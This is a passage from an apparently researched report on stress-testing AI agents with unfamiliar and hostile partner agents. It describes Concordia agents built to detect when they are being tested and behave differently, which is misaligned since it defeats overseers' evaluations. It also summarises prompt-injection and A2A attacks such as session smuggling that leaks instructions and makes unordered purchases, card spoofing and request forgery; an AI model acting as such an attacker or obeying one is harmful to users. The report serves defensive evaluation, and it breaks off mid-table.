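The experiments used four small two-player games. In one, both players walk to corners of a grid. Meeting in the same corner scores 8 or 10, and some combinations of different corners still score 6. The new method found partners for all four corners. Two earlier methods missed some because they looked for partners that do badly with everyone except their intended teammate, and players who went to different corners could still score fairly well. Agents trained with the new partners scored significantly higher with unfamiliar, hand-written partners in three of the four games. Even in a small game with six possible orders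 for collecting objects, however, the method found partners for only four or five of them. The number of best responses in an open-ended negotiation is unknown.

ZSC-Eval applies the same idea to test partners. It trains each candidate partner on the team's score plus an extra reward for particular events, so that one cook might prefer to handle plates and another to avoid the stove. It then trains a best response to each candidate and describes that response by how often the same events occur. The final selection favours candidates whose best responses differ from one another, as measured by the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two partners whose best responses have similarity s to each other and 1 to themselves, the determinant is 1 − s², which ranges from 0 if the partners require the same behaviour to 1 if they require entirely different behaviour. The toolkit also adds half-trained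 versions of the selected partners, because real partners vary in skill.

To check whether tests with artificial partners give the same results as tests with people, Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well the resulting agents played with human partners, then repeated the ranking with artificial partners. They compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

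| Partners in the test | Agreement with human ranking, first kitchen | Agreement with human ranking, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the figure from 1.00 to 0.90, so small differences mean little. The 0.10 is harder to dismiss. A developer who tested the methods with self-play partners in that kitchen would have learned almost nothing about how they performed with people.

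ZSC-Eval's scoring is less suited to safety testing. It divides an agent's score with a partner by the score of the best response to that partner, a measure closely related to regret. The guarded buyer's agent would get 7/10 with the cooperative seller and 5/5 with the tough one, but the best possible result with the malicious seller is 0, so the ratio is undefined. The toolkit then averages only the middle half of the results. An agent could therefore fail completely with three of twelve partners without changing that average, and a safety tester most needs to know about those three.

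A more basic limit of choosing partners by their best responses is that it can miss lapses in skills the agent mostly has. Suppose two sellers require the procurement agent to recheck its spending limit before every payment, but only one splits orders and changes the currency, which makes the agent skip the check. The best response to both sellers is the same, so a selection that maximises coverage might drop the one that exposes the flaw. Coverage is good at revealing skills an agent lacks, but finding lapses takes many partners that make the same demand in different ways. ZSC-Eval's partners also never sabotage the team, because their reward includes the team's score, so testers need a separate set of hostile partners.

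### The Concordia contest

Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, tests them with unfamiliar partners in games where the players' interests partly overlap. It separates the *substrate* (the rules and surroundings) from the *background population* (the other agents present), so a tester can change either one while keeping the other fixed.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They report on a contest held in late 2024 with 197 participants, in which 25 teams submitted a final agent. The teams had two months to try their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams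 could compete only through the code around it.

The scenarios came from five substrates. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated a defence pact against raiders, and contestants in a reality show played simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The agents described what they wanted to do in plain language, and a "game master", itself based on a language model, decided what happened. The organisers wrote background characters that behaved in familiar human ways, such as being naively altruistic, being stubborn, or cooperating only if others did.

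Each agent played in two modes. In *visitor* mode, it joined a group made up mostly of background characters, which tested whether it could recognise and adapt to their habits. In *resident* mode, most of the group were copies of the tested agent, which tested whether the copies kept cooperating when a few strangers joined. A tester of procurement agents could use visitor mode for a newcomer to an established marketplace and resident mode for a popular product that dominates one.

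The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers called the rational agent. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for them. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents commonly lost sight of the task or made selfish decisions, and teams complained that their agents often said one thing and did another.

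The five best agents and the baseline then played against each other. Both phases used Elo ratings, but the ratings are not comparable between phases.

| Agent, by its main idea | Held-out scenarios: rank of 26 | Elo | Cross-play: rank of 6 | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for common ground while tracking its own profit | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| Models the situation, then asks for a "trusted advisor's" view | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
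| Picks the action with the smallest expected loss | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| Considers the others' mental states and avoids risk | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| Rational-agent baseline | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |
| Switches between several "expert" personalities | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |

The agent that did best on the held-out scenarios came last in cross-play, where its partners came from other teams. Part of this reversal is probably noise, because its 24-point lead over the eventual winner on the held-out scenarios corresponds to an expected win rate of only 53%. The 128-point gap between them in cross-play corresponds to 68%. Under three other ways of ranking the cross-play results, the top three are the same, but the former leader is fourth and the baseline is last. The results are still a reason for developers not to test only with partners from a single source, even if that source has kept them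 secret.

Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios. Teams watched the leaderboard and adjusted their strategies to what seemed to be working, which would have encouraged such tuning. However, participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which may explain some of the drop.

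Gemma 2 9B is far weaker than the models behind today's commercial agents, so the average score is a poor guide to how those agents would perform. The change in ranking with different partners may generalize better, because it occurred even though all the agents ran on the same model. Differences in the surrounding code were evidently large enough to cause it.

### Markets and teams with different models

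An agent that passes tests with each seller separately may still behave unexpectedly when several sellers answer at once. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built an open-source simulated market to study this. Assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for businesses. They can search, exchange messages, propose orders, pay and check for new messages. At first, an assistant doesn't know which restaurant has the right dishes or what they cost, and a restaurant doesn't know the customer's budget, so each has to ask.

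Leading models of 2025 came close to the best possible outcome for customers and businesses, but only when the search function worked ideally. Results worsened sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. Testing with one seller at a time can't reveal this bias because the agent has only one proposal to choose from. In a test with several sellers, the tester can detect it by sending the same proposals in a different order. If the agent then buys from a different seller, it is responding to speed, and a dishonest seller could exploit that by answering quickly.

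The market's interface accepts simple rule-based programs as well as language models, so outside developers could bring their own agents. Bansal and colleagues used only synthetic data about Mexican restaurants and contractors, which makes the experiments safe and repeatable but less like a real market.

Experiments that deliberately mix models from different vendors are still small. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one copy of xAI's Grok 3 Mini into Hanabi teams otherwise made up of OpenAI's o4-mini. In self-play, the two models had averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points. The mixed teams scored between these levels, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw. A plausible reason is that the language models used ordinary hinting conventions learned from human text, whereas Hu and colleagues' older agents had invented private codes. This would be good news for agents from different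 vendors, but *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* calls the evidence preliminary. It comes from one pair of models, both now old, in a game where all players share the same goal.

*Cattle Trade* (2026) mixes models in a competitive game of bidding, bluffing and bargaining. Six language models played 60 games in 15 groups of four. Each model also played alone against three scripted programs, in seven combinations and 168 games altogether. This design is useful for testing before release because the scripted programs behave the same way every time, which lets a developer compare two versions of its agent fairly, and the mixed groups add partners that can behave unexpectedly. Since such games measure points, a tester interested in safety would also have to record lies, leaks and broken agreements, all of which may well raise an agent's score.

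### When the partners are only simulated

Most developers can't test with other vendors' agents, so they prompt a language model to play plausible partners. This is weaker than joint testing, but some simulated partners are much more informative than others.

Prompted partners may vary too little. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the negotiation platform NegotiationArena revealed limited strategic diversity across models in 2024. If different models bargain in similar ways, one model given 20 different character descriptions may vary even less. Prompted partners may also fail to stay in character. The organisers of the Concordia contest found inconsistencies between what agents were designed to do and what they did. A seller told to be stubborn may therefore give in after three messages, and the results for "stubborn sellers" would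 then not show how the tested agent handles a stubborn seller.

The tester can check the logs for both problems, for example by measuring how fast each seller lowers its price, how often it changes its terms and when it walks away. If sellers with different descriptions produce the same figures, they count as one type. Scripted sellers are better when the test needs an exact behaviour, such as always replying after two days, but they handle unexpected questions badly.

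The tester should also repeat the test with a different model playing the partners. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that negotiation results can depend on the model and the test configuration, so it runs its protocol on two models. If an agent's failure rate with stubborn sellers is 2% when one model plays them and 15% when another does, "stubborn" is too loose a description to support a single failure rate.

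Copies of the developer's own agent are the easiest partners to obtain, but testing with them can greatly overstate how well the agent will do with strangers. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, twenty members of a board-game club each played Hanabi with two programs. One program, trained by self-play, had averaged 23.99 points with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. With people it averaged 9.15, less than half of what a tester would have predicted from either of those scores. The other program, trained by other-play, averaged 15.75 with people and did better than the self-play program in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same cards, with two ties.

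When an agent is tested with copies of itself, a failure is more informative than a success. Hu and colleagues argue that agents that cannot coordinate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to coordinate with agents trained differently, let alone with people. Copies also belong in the test because a popular agent will interact with copies of itself after release. Some of the worst problems, such as the flooded job queue in Anthropic's experiments, arise among agents that behave alike.

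An agent may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Two teams in the Concordia contest designed their agents to do this. One agent, Sherlock, looked for copies of itself to work out whether it was in resident or visitor mode, then changed its strategy to suit. Another, Secret AIgent, detected its copies so that it could cooperate with them. They ranked only 23rd and 20th out of 26, but any results they achieved among their own copies would be a poor guide to how they treat strangers. Because the teams programmed the detection deliberately, the contest doesn't show how often a language model would adapt to a test unprompted.

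A developer can check whether its agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test by running it with the same partners twice, once in an obvious test environment and once with the clues removed. The clues might include invented company names, suspiciously round prices, sellers that all reply at once and a market with no history. If the agent fails more often without the clues, the developer should base its estimate of the failure rate on those runs. If the failure rate stays the same, the agent may still be responding to a clue the developer missed.

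## Shared libraries of hostile test partners

A stress test with unfamiliar partners needs to include some that try to make the agent fail. Developers can build these themselves, but they will tend to think of attacks they have already defended against, and they will repeat much of each other's work. The alternative is a *reference library*, a maintained collection of test partners that many developers use before release. One entry might be a seller that raises its price after the buyer has agreed, and another might be a seller that tries to find out the buyer's budget. Every buyer's agent would face the same entries, so deployers could compare the results.

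### Proposals and working tools

Some contributions are still only suggestions. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) recommends standard evaluations and sharing AI-specific threat intelligence as research goals. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) outlines a test in which agents with agent cards work on a shared task under attack, and the tester counts how many agents the attack compromises.

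Other parts already work. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBeats*, make the examiner an agent that communicates with the tested agent over A2A and provides tools through MCP. Developers normally have to write new code to connect an agent to each benchmark. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) explains that with this design, an agent that implements A2A once can face any number of examiners. A five-month competition attracted 298 examiners and 467 agents to test, which is good evidence that a common interface suits many independent builders, although an examiner need not be hostile.

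*ProofAgent Harness* (2026) provides a library of hostile content, grouped into families of "traps" such as impersonation, false urgency and pressure to break privacy rules. Outsiders can add traps without changing the rest of the program. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides 46 attack scenarios for comparing automated attack tools. The scenarios are set in ten open-source applications, including a shop with buyer and merchant agents. *GreyZone* connects four attack tools but reports only two preliminary case studies, both with the same tool.

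Public contests are the largest source of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants found 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. All 13 failed at least once, with 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeding, depending on the model. But the attacks in this later contest were text in emails, files and web pages, which cannot respond to the agent as a partner can.

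A developer could combine these parts today, but no organisation appears to maintain a shared collection of hostile partner agents that competing vendors all test against before release.

### What an entry needs

"A dishonest seller" is too vague for a library entry, because two developers could build very different sellers from it. Zhou and colleagues define a scenario by the application, its starting state, its security policy, the attacker's objective, the limits on the attacker, and a program that decides whether the attack succeeded. Adapted to partner agents, an entry could look like this:

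| Field | What the entry fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The protocol, and how the agents find each other | A2A 1.0, with a card in the marketplace directory |
| Goal | The outcome the partner tries to cause | The buyer pays more than its current limit |
| Permissions | What the partner knows and can do | It can change its own offers but has no access to the payment system |
| Query budget | How many attempts and messages it gets | 25 deals of up to 40 messages each |
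| Adaptation | What it can learn from, and when | It remembers earlier deals and changes its approach |
| Harm score | The evidence of failure, and its severity | Payment records show the amount above the limit |

The result of a test can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, language models attacked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded in at most 1% of battles on the first attempt but in 8% to 17% within 15 attempts, and the rate was still rising when the attempts ran out. Attackers also did better when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies. On three scenarios, they won 13 of 36 battles with this record and none without it.

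Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also support giving attackers several attempts. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an attacker planting instructions in data that an agent would read. Over five malicious tasks, the attacker's average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the tasks must have been much harder than others.

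Those five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so their average is a poor measure of harm. A library should report each kind of harm separately and rely on records of what happened rather than on what the agent says it did. In one of the shop scenarios, a third-party seller tries to make the buyer's agent email it a customer's account and order details, and the scoring program checks the outgoing mail for real customer data.

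A run doesn't count as a pass if it times out or the attack never reaches the agent. The operator also has to restore the starting state between runs, since an attack can leave behind altered files or memories that affect the next run.

### A2ASecBench

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a library for A2A. It is a benchmark built around six attacks. Two are supply-chain manipulations, which exploit how agents choose their partners. The other four exploit weaknesses in the protocol's logic, meaning how agents handle tasks, links and files once they are working together.

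| Attack | What the hostile side does | Success rate | Success rate with a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing (supply chain) | Imitates a trusted agent's card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking (supply chain) | Advertises harmless skills and hides others | 100% | Not tested |
| Cycle overflow (logic) | Gets agents to pass work around in a loop | 100% | 66–73% |
| Half-open task flooding (logic) | Leaves many tasks waiting for input | 100% | 85–91% |
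| Request forgery (logic) | Uses a link to make an agent fetch private data | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection (logic) | Returns a document with active code in it | 100% | 91–94% |

Li, Chu and colleagues adapted the tested system from the A2A project's official samples to travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent passed user requests through three clients to three remote agents, and all four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranges in the table cover the three domains. For card spoofing, they are averages over several models, of which Grok 4 did best.

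The benchmark also includes ordinary tasks, so an agent can't score well overall by refusing everything. On these tasks, a single cloaked agent did damage beyond its own work. In healthcare, the system's score fell from 0.87 to 0.60.

The 100% rates are weak evidence about commercial products. Sample programs exist to demonstrate a protocol and may have few defences, and these samples predate A2A's first stable version. Some success criteria also favour the attacker. Script injection, for example, counted as successful once a marked document reached the client agent, whether or not a browser then ran the code. In the spoofing test, the agent had to pick one genuine card from among ten imitations. An agent choosing at random would have failed 91% of the time, so the models did only a little better than chance. They may have had little information for telling the cards apart, which is an argument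 for signed cards.

Li, Chu and colleagues placed the guardrail, a commercial-grade filter from NVIDIA, between the user and the system. It could not inspect the messages between agents from that position, which may partly explain why it helped so little. The attacks also work outside A2A. All six succeeded at least 98% of the time on a rival protocol called ANP, and the three that apply to LangGraph, a framework for building agents, succeeded every time.

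Several of these weaknesses have ordinary engineering remedies. A deployer can cap the number of tasks waiting for input or limit how often work circulates. A fixed test is then enough to check that the limit exists and still works after an update, as with a spending limit in the payment system.

### Attacks through a continuing session

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has shown how a hostile partner can spread an attack over a whole conversation. In its two demonstrations, a financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for market news over A2A. Before delivering the news, the research assistant used the open session to ask extra questions and add requirements. In one demonstration, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it bought ten shares that the user had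 not ordered. The user still received the news, and an ordinary chat window would probably have shown nothing else.

Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling and does not consider it a vulnerability in A2A itself, because the technique could work with any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation, if one agent trusts the other too readily. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use, and two demonstrations can't establish how often it would succeed. They do show that a library of single messages would miss this attack. To reproduce it, an entry has to carry on a conversation with the tested agent, and its scoring has to cover everything that agent did during the session, including actions unrelated to the original request.

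A continuing session can also help the agent under attack. In an experiment on three scenarios in *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers won 57% of battles against agents that began each attempt afresh, but 31% against agents that remembered previous attempts. The size of the difference is uncertain because the experiment had 54 battles in each condition and used a single attacking model. A library should probably include tests of both arrangements, since a hostile seller can often open a new session when the old one goes badly.

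### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

CAISI's hijacking tests show how much a fixed collection of attacks can understate the danger. The strongest attack already in the public test suite succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On other tasks in the same workplace, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three environments not used to develop them. Although the model is old, a fixed collection can understate the danger to newer models in the same way.

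In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated searches. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test and 96% of the adapted attacks. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

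These attackers had a lot of computing power, and some knew how the defence worked, so the 90% figure does not predict how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, but their results are strong evidence that passing a fixed test reveals little about how a defence will perform against a determined attacker, as the hardened Go programs also showed.

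Some entries in a shared library can be adaptive programs that search each agent for weaknesses within a stated budget, so each agent faces attacks suited to it. But agents then no longer face identical tests, and a lucky search can make one agent look worse than an equally good one. Fixed entries remain useful for checking that an old fault has not returned.

### Overfitting to the library

Suppose a library has 100 independent items and an agent's true pass rate is 80%. The standard error of its score in one run is

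√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions with independent results and publishes only the best, that score will be about 87% on average, although none of the versions is better than the others. With 1,000 items, the best of 20 would average about 82%.

Detailed feedback makes the problem worse. A developer that learns which 20 items its agent failed can fix them one by one and score close to 100%, while the agent's true pass rate barely changes. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports a repair that worked in only some scenarios. The researchers added a paragraph telling the models to prefer the original task when later material contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none in two scenarios about false authority, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in a scenario about protecting a password. A library with only the two authority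 scenarios would have made the repair look complete.

A library can keep some entries sealed, like the hidden partners in a stress test. If the developer in the example chooses one version and submits it for a single run on sealed entries, the expected score returns to 80%. The competition behind *Adaptive Adversaries* had ten scenarios for development and 21 others for scoring. The researchers have since released the 21 scoring scenarios, so those scenarios can no longer serve as sealed tests for new agents.

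Test partners are harder to keep secret than exam questions because the tested agent has to talk to them. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, it can read the conversation and learn how the partner behaves. If the developer gives the agent to the library's operator instead, it may expose its product. Liu and colleagues propose five ways to run a test, to suit different needs for openness, privacy and reproducibility, but any partner that many agents meet will eventually become familiar.

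Partners therefore need replacing. Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new contests every quarter, with new scenarios and current models. Their data suggest that new attacks won't run out soon, because successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the contest. However, if the October partners are easier than the July ones, a score of 85% in October is not comparable with 80% in July. The operator can correct for this by running a few unchanged reference agents against both sets of partners.

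Limits on submissions reduce the advantage of repeated attempts if a company can't evade them by entering under several names. Publishing the number of attempts beside the score also helps. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed that leaderboards for machine-learning contests should change a competitor's score only if a new submission beats their previous best by a clear margin. This gives competitors much less information about which small changes happened to help.

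### The case against sharing

A library of working attacks would also help criminals. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) commits to publishing its attack tests on the grounds that the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk of misuse. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that withholding their methods would leave people relying on defences that only appear to work.

Dziemian and colleagues published their test software and 95 attacks that had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the British and American government institutes everything. Such tiered access seems the better default for attacks that still work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against the more robust models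 were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but that the reverse was not true. Publishing the attacks most useful for testing the best agents could therefore do the most damage to users of weaker ones.

Antivirus companies have faced this problem for decades. They compete for customers, but their researchers exchange malware samples, mostly within vetted groups, and the industry's testing organisation, AMTSO, runs a shared repository for testers. Anyone can check that a scanner is switched on by using the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as a virus. An agent library could likewise use dummy passwords and marked documents in tests that don't require real harm.

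Another objection is that developers will advertise a pass as proof of safety. For years, the magazine *Virus Bulletin* gave its VB100 award to scanners that raised no false alarms and caught every virus on a list of those known to be circulating. Vendors could obtain the listed viruses, so the award was poor evidence of protection against new ones. Some testers therefore stopped updating a scanner and tried it on malware that appeared later. A library could do the same by testing the July version of an agent with partners added between then and October.

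A pass can also mean that the attack was too weak. In six of the 21 scenarios in the main experiment of *Adaptive Adversaries*, no attack succeeded against any of the three models. This could be because the models were robust or because the attackers were poor. An operator can check for weak attacks by running each library entry against an agent with a deliberately planted flaw. If an entry can't exploit even that flaw, passing it is little evidence that an agent is safe.

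The hardest objection to answer is that a common library gives everyone the same blind spots. Antivirus vendors, for example, have copied each other's mistakes. Around 2010, Kaspersky labelled ten harmless files as malware and uploaded them to VirusTotal, which shares the verdicts of many scanners. Within ten days, products from up to 14 other companies were flagging the files too.

The choice of entries can also decide which agent looks safest. In a larger follow-up in *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers extracted the password from Claude Opus 4.6 in 38 of 60 battles and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. In the scenario where they forged a reviewer's authority, they succeeded against Opus in none and against Gemini in 47 of 60. A library with only one of these scenarios would give the wrong ranking to anyone worried about the other scenario.

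Drawing partners from several independent sources should help. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also made three times as many attempts, which may explain part of the gain. Developers would still need to spend some of their testing budget on hostile partners from outside the library, especially once most of their competitors had trained on it.

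## When passing a common test makes agents safe with each other

An agent that passes every test in a shared library has been tested only with the partners in that library. If two agents pass, it is still unclear what will happen when they interact, because nobody has run them together. Testing every pair of products is impractical, so a common test would be much more useful if passing it also made agents safe with each other.

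In October 2026, Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied when passing a common test makes agents safe with each other. In their scheme, a regulator publishes a set of reference agents, the *seed*, and each developer tests its agent against the seed alone, without seeing any competitor's agent. The seed consists of agents that the regulator wants future agents to work with, unlike a library's hostile partners, which try to make an agent fail. The seed can include products already in service.

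### Two agents that pass and then fail together

Li and colleagues begin by representing each agent as a point in a plane. A group is safe if no two of its points are more than a distance δ apart. The seed is a single point, so a new point passes if it lies within δ of the seed. But two developers' points can both pass while lying on opposite sides of the seed, up to 2δ apart, and they are unsafe with each other if they are more than δ apart.

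The paper has no example with purchasing agents, but it is easy to build one on the earlier confusion over tax. Suppose tax is 20% and a marketplace has four products:

- The *reference agent* states every price both with and without tax when it sells, and asks for both figures in its first message when it buys.
- The *hasty buyer* assumes that a single price includes tax.
- The *terse seller* gives only the price without tax, unless the buyer asks for both.
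- The *careful buyer* asks what a single price includes before it orders.

The hasty buyer passes a test with the reference agent because the reference agent always gives it both figures, and the terse seller passes because the reference agent always asks for both. When the two meet, the terse seller quotes $9,000. The hasty buyer, whose limit is $10,000, accepts and then owes $10,800.

### The definitions

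Li and colleagues call the shared setting an *arena*. It has four parts: the space Π of all agents that could enter, the observable outcomes, a rule that gives the possible outcomes for any arrangement of agents, and the set B of unacceptable outcomes. An arrangement is an ordered list in which the same agent may appear several times. The order matters because agents can have different roles, such as buyer and seller or front car and rear car.

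*Compatible* means the same as before: no arrangement of a set's members can lead to an outcome in B. The seed F₀ must itself be compatible. The other terms build on this:

- An agent π is *seed-compatible* if F₀ ∪ {π} is compatible, so it works with the seed and with its own copies.
- A *maximal compatible set* contains the seed and cannot take in any further agent without becoming incompatible.
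- An agent π is *future-proof* if F ∪ {π} is compatible for every compatible set F that contains the seed.

Suppose the seed in the marketplace is the reference agent. All four products are seed-compatible, and the only conflict is between the hasty buyer and the terse seller. There are therefore two maximal compatible sets, one with the hasty buyer and one with the terse seller. The reference agent and the careful buyer are future-proof because they belong to both sets.

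### Unions, intersections and larger seeds

The seed-compatible agents are exactly the union of the maximal compatible sets. If we start with the seed and any agent that works with it, then keep adding compatible agents until no more fit, we get a maximal compatible set containing that agent. Conversely, every member of a maximal compatible set works with the seed, because any part of a compatible set is also compatible. The agents that work with the seed are therefore all safe together only if there is a single maximal compatible set.

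Li and colleagues interpret each maximal compatible set as a convention, such as driving on the left or on the right. A seed that doesn't determine the convention will admit both left-side and right-side drivers.

The future-proof agents are those that belong to every maximal compatible set. An agent missing from one of these sets would make that set unsafe by joining it, so it isn't future-proof. An agent that belongs to all of them can join any compatible group containing the seed, because every such group is part of a maximal compatible set, which also includes the agent. All future-proof agents are therefore safe with each other, even if their developers have never been in contact.

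Adding agents to the seed never makes the future-proof set smaller. It rules out the maximal compatible sets that lack the new seed agents, and an intersection of fewer sets can only stay the same or grow. Meanwhile, fewer agents may work with the seed. Points on a line show both effects, with δ equal to 1 metre:

| Seed points | Points that are safe with the seed | Future-proof points |
|---|---|---|
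| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 only |
| 0 and 0.6 | −0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With seed points at 0 and 1, any two points that are safe with the seed are also safe with each other. The regulator achieves this by excluding half of the original range.

In the marketplace, the regulator could add the terse seller to the seed. The hasty buyer would then fail, and the three remaining products would all be safe together. This would also settle that a single price excludes tax. An assume-guarantee contract would state that convention as a rule, while a seed conveys it through examples. Li and colleagues think seeds have an advantage when the rule is hard to write in advance or when some participants, such as human drivers, are already present. The regulator can also start with a small seed and commit to more detailed conventions later.

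### What a test against the seed can detect

A developer that has only the seed cannot directly check whether its agent is compatible with every possible group. It can run arrangements of the seed agents and copies of its own agent, then accept or reject its agent based on the outcomes. If two agents produce the same outcomes in every arrangement, any such test must accept both or reject both.

A test is sound if every agent it accepts is future-proof. Its *testing loss* is the set of future-proof agents that it rejects. A test that rejects everything is sound, but its testing loss contains every future-proof agent. Even the best sound test has to reject a future-proof agent if an agent that isn't future-proof produces identical outcomes.

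A sound test that records only pass or fail can therefore have to reject every agent. Every seed-compatible agent passes every experiment with the seed, so their records are identical. If even one of them isn't future-proof, a sound test has to reject them all. In the marketplace with the original seed, such a test would reject the careful buyer and even a copy of the reference agent.

Richer records often help the tester tell agents apart. For example, a tester that keeps the trajectories of cars can distinguish a car that stopped well clear from one that nearly crashed. But even with a full transcript of the marketplace tests, the tester couldn't distinguish the careful buyer from the hasty one, because the reference agent always states both figures and the careful buyer never has a reason to ask. Adding the terse seller to the seed would expose the difference. Li and colleagues expect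 that a seed whose experiments produce more varied interactions will distinguish more agents.

### Braking cars

In the first case study, cars follow each other in one lane at the same speed v₀ and with the same gap g₀. They differ in their braking rate b and their reaction delay τ, which together determine the stopping distance:

h = v₀·τ + v₀² / (2b)

The leading car makes an emergency stop, and a simulation records the smallest gap between neighbouring cars.

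Suppose the cars travel at 20 metres per second with gaps of 20 metres, and the seed is one car that brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second. It needs 50 metres to stop. Two developers now test their cars with it. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

- The *hard braker* slows at 6.25 m/s² after half a second and covers 32 metres while braking. A car behind it has 20 + 32 = 52 metres, so the seed car stops 2 metres short of it.
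- The *gentle braker* slows at 4 m/s² after 0.4 seconds and needs 58 metres. Behind the seed car it has 60 metres, so it also stops with 2 metres to spare.

Both cars also work with the seed car in the opposite order and with copies of themselves. But if the gentle braker follows the hard braker, it needs 58 metres to stop and has only 52, so it crashes.

Li and colleagues derive the exact condition for a car to be future-proof:

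b ≤ B and h ≤ max{H, g₀ + v₀² / (2·b_lim)}

Here B is the hardest braking rate and H the longest stopping distance in the seed, and b_lim is the hardest braking that any car can achieve. A future-proof car must brake no harder than B. It must also stop within H, unless it can safely follow a car that brakes at b_lim. If b_lim is 10 m/s² in the example, a future-proof car can brake at no more than 5 m/s² and must stop within 50 metres. The hard braker exceeds the braking limit, and the gentle braker exceeds the stopping-distance limit.

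A developer can check both limits using only the seed car. When the seed car follows a copy of itself, 10 metres remain between them at the end. The tester can require at least 10 metres both when the new car drives ahead of the seed car and when it follows. Each developer's car leaves only 2 metres in one of these positions, so both cars fail.

In this case study, every non-empty seed allows a test with no testing loss, because the recorded gaps are detailed enough to identify each car's braking rate and reaction delay. If the tester recorded only whether the cars crashed, they could not distinguish the hard braker or the gentle braker from the seed car.

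### Warehouse robots

In the second case study, robots deliver goods on a grid. They all plan routes the same way and differ only in when they stop for each other. Each design specifies which of eight nearby cells a robot watches, so there are 2⁸ = 256 designs. A robot stops if another active robot occupies a watched cell. A group fails if its robots collide or take more than ten times as long as the longest individual route requires.

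Only 38 of the 256 designs are compatible with their own copies. Of these, 18 give way only to the left, 16 give way only to the right, and four do both. Any left-only robot will collide with any right-only robot in some arrangement, so at least 18 × 16 = 288 of the 703 possible pairs are incompatible. The 38 designs form 96 maximal compatible sets, most of which are pairs and none of which has more than five members. A warehouse operator that admitted every design that passed a test with its own copies would very probably have accidents or deadlocks.

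Li and colleagues then varied the seed, using five designs that all work together. They numbered these designs 1 to 5 and started with design 5 as the only seed agent.

| Seed | Maximal compatible sets containing it | Future-proof designs |
|---|---|---|
| {5} | 6 | 5 |
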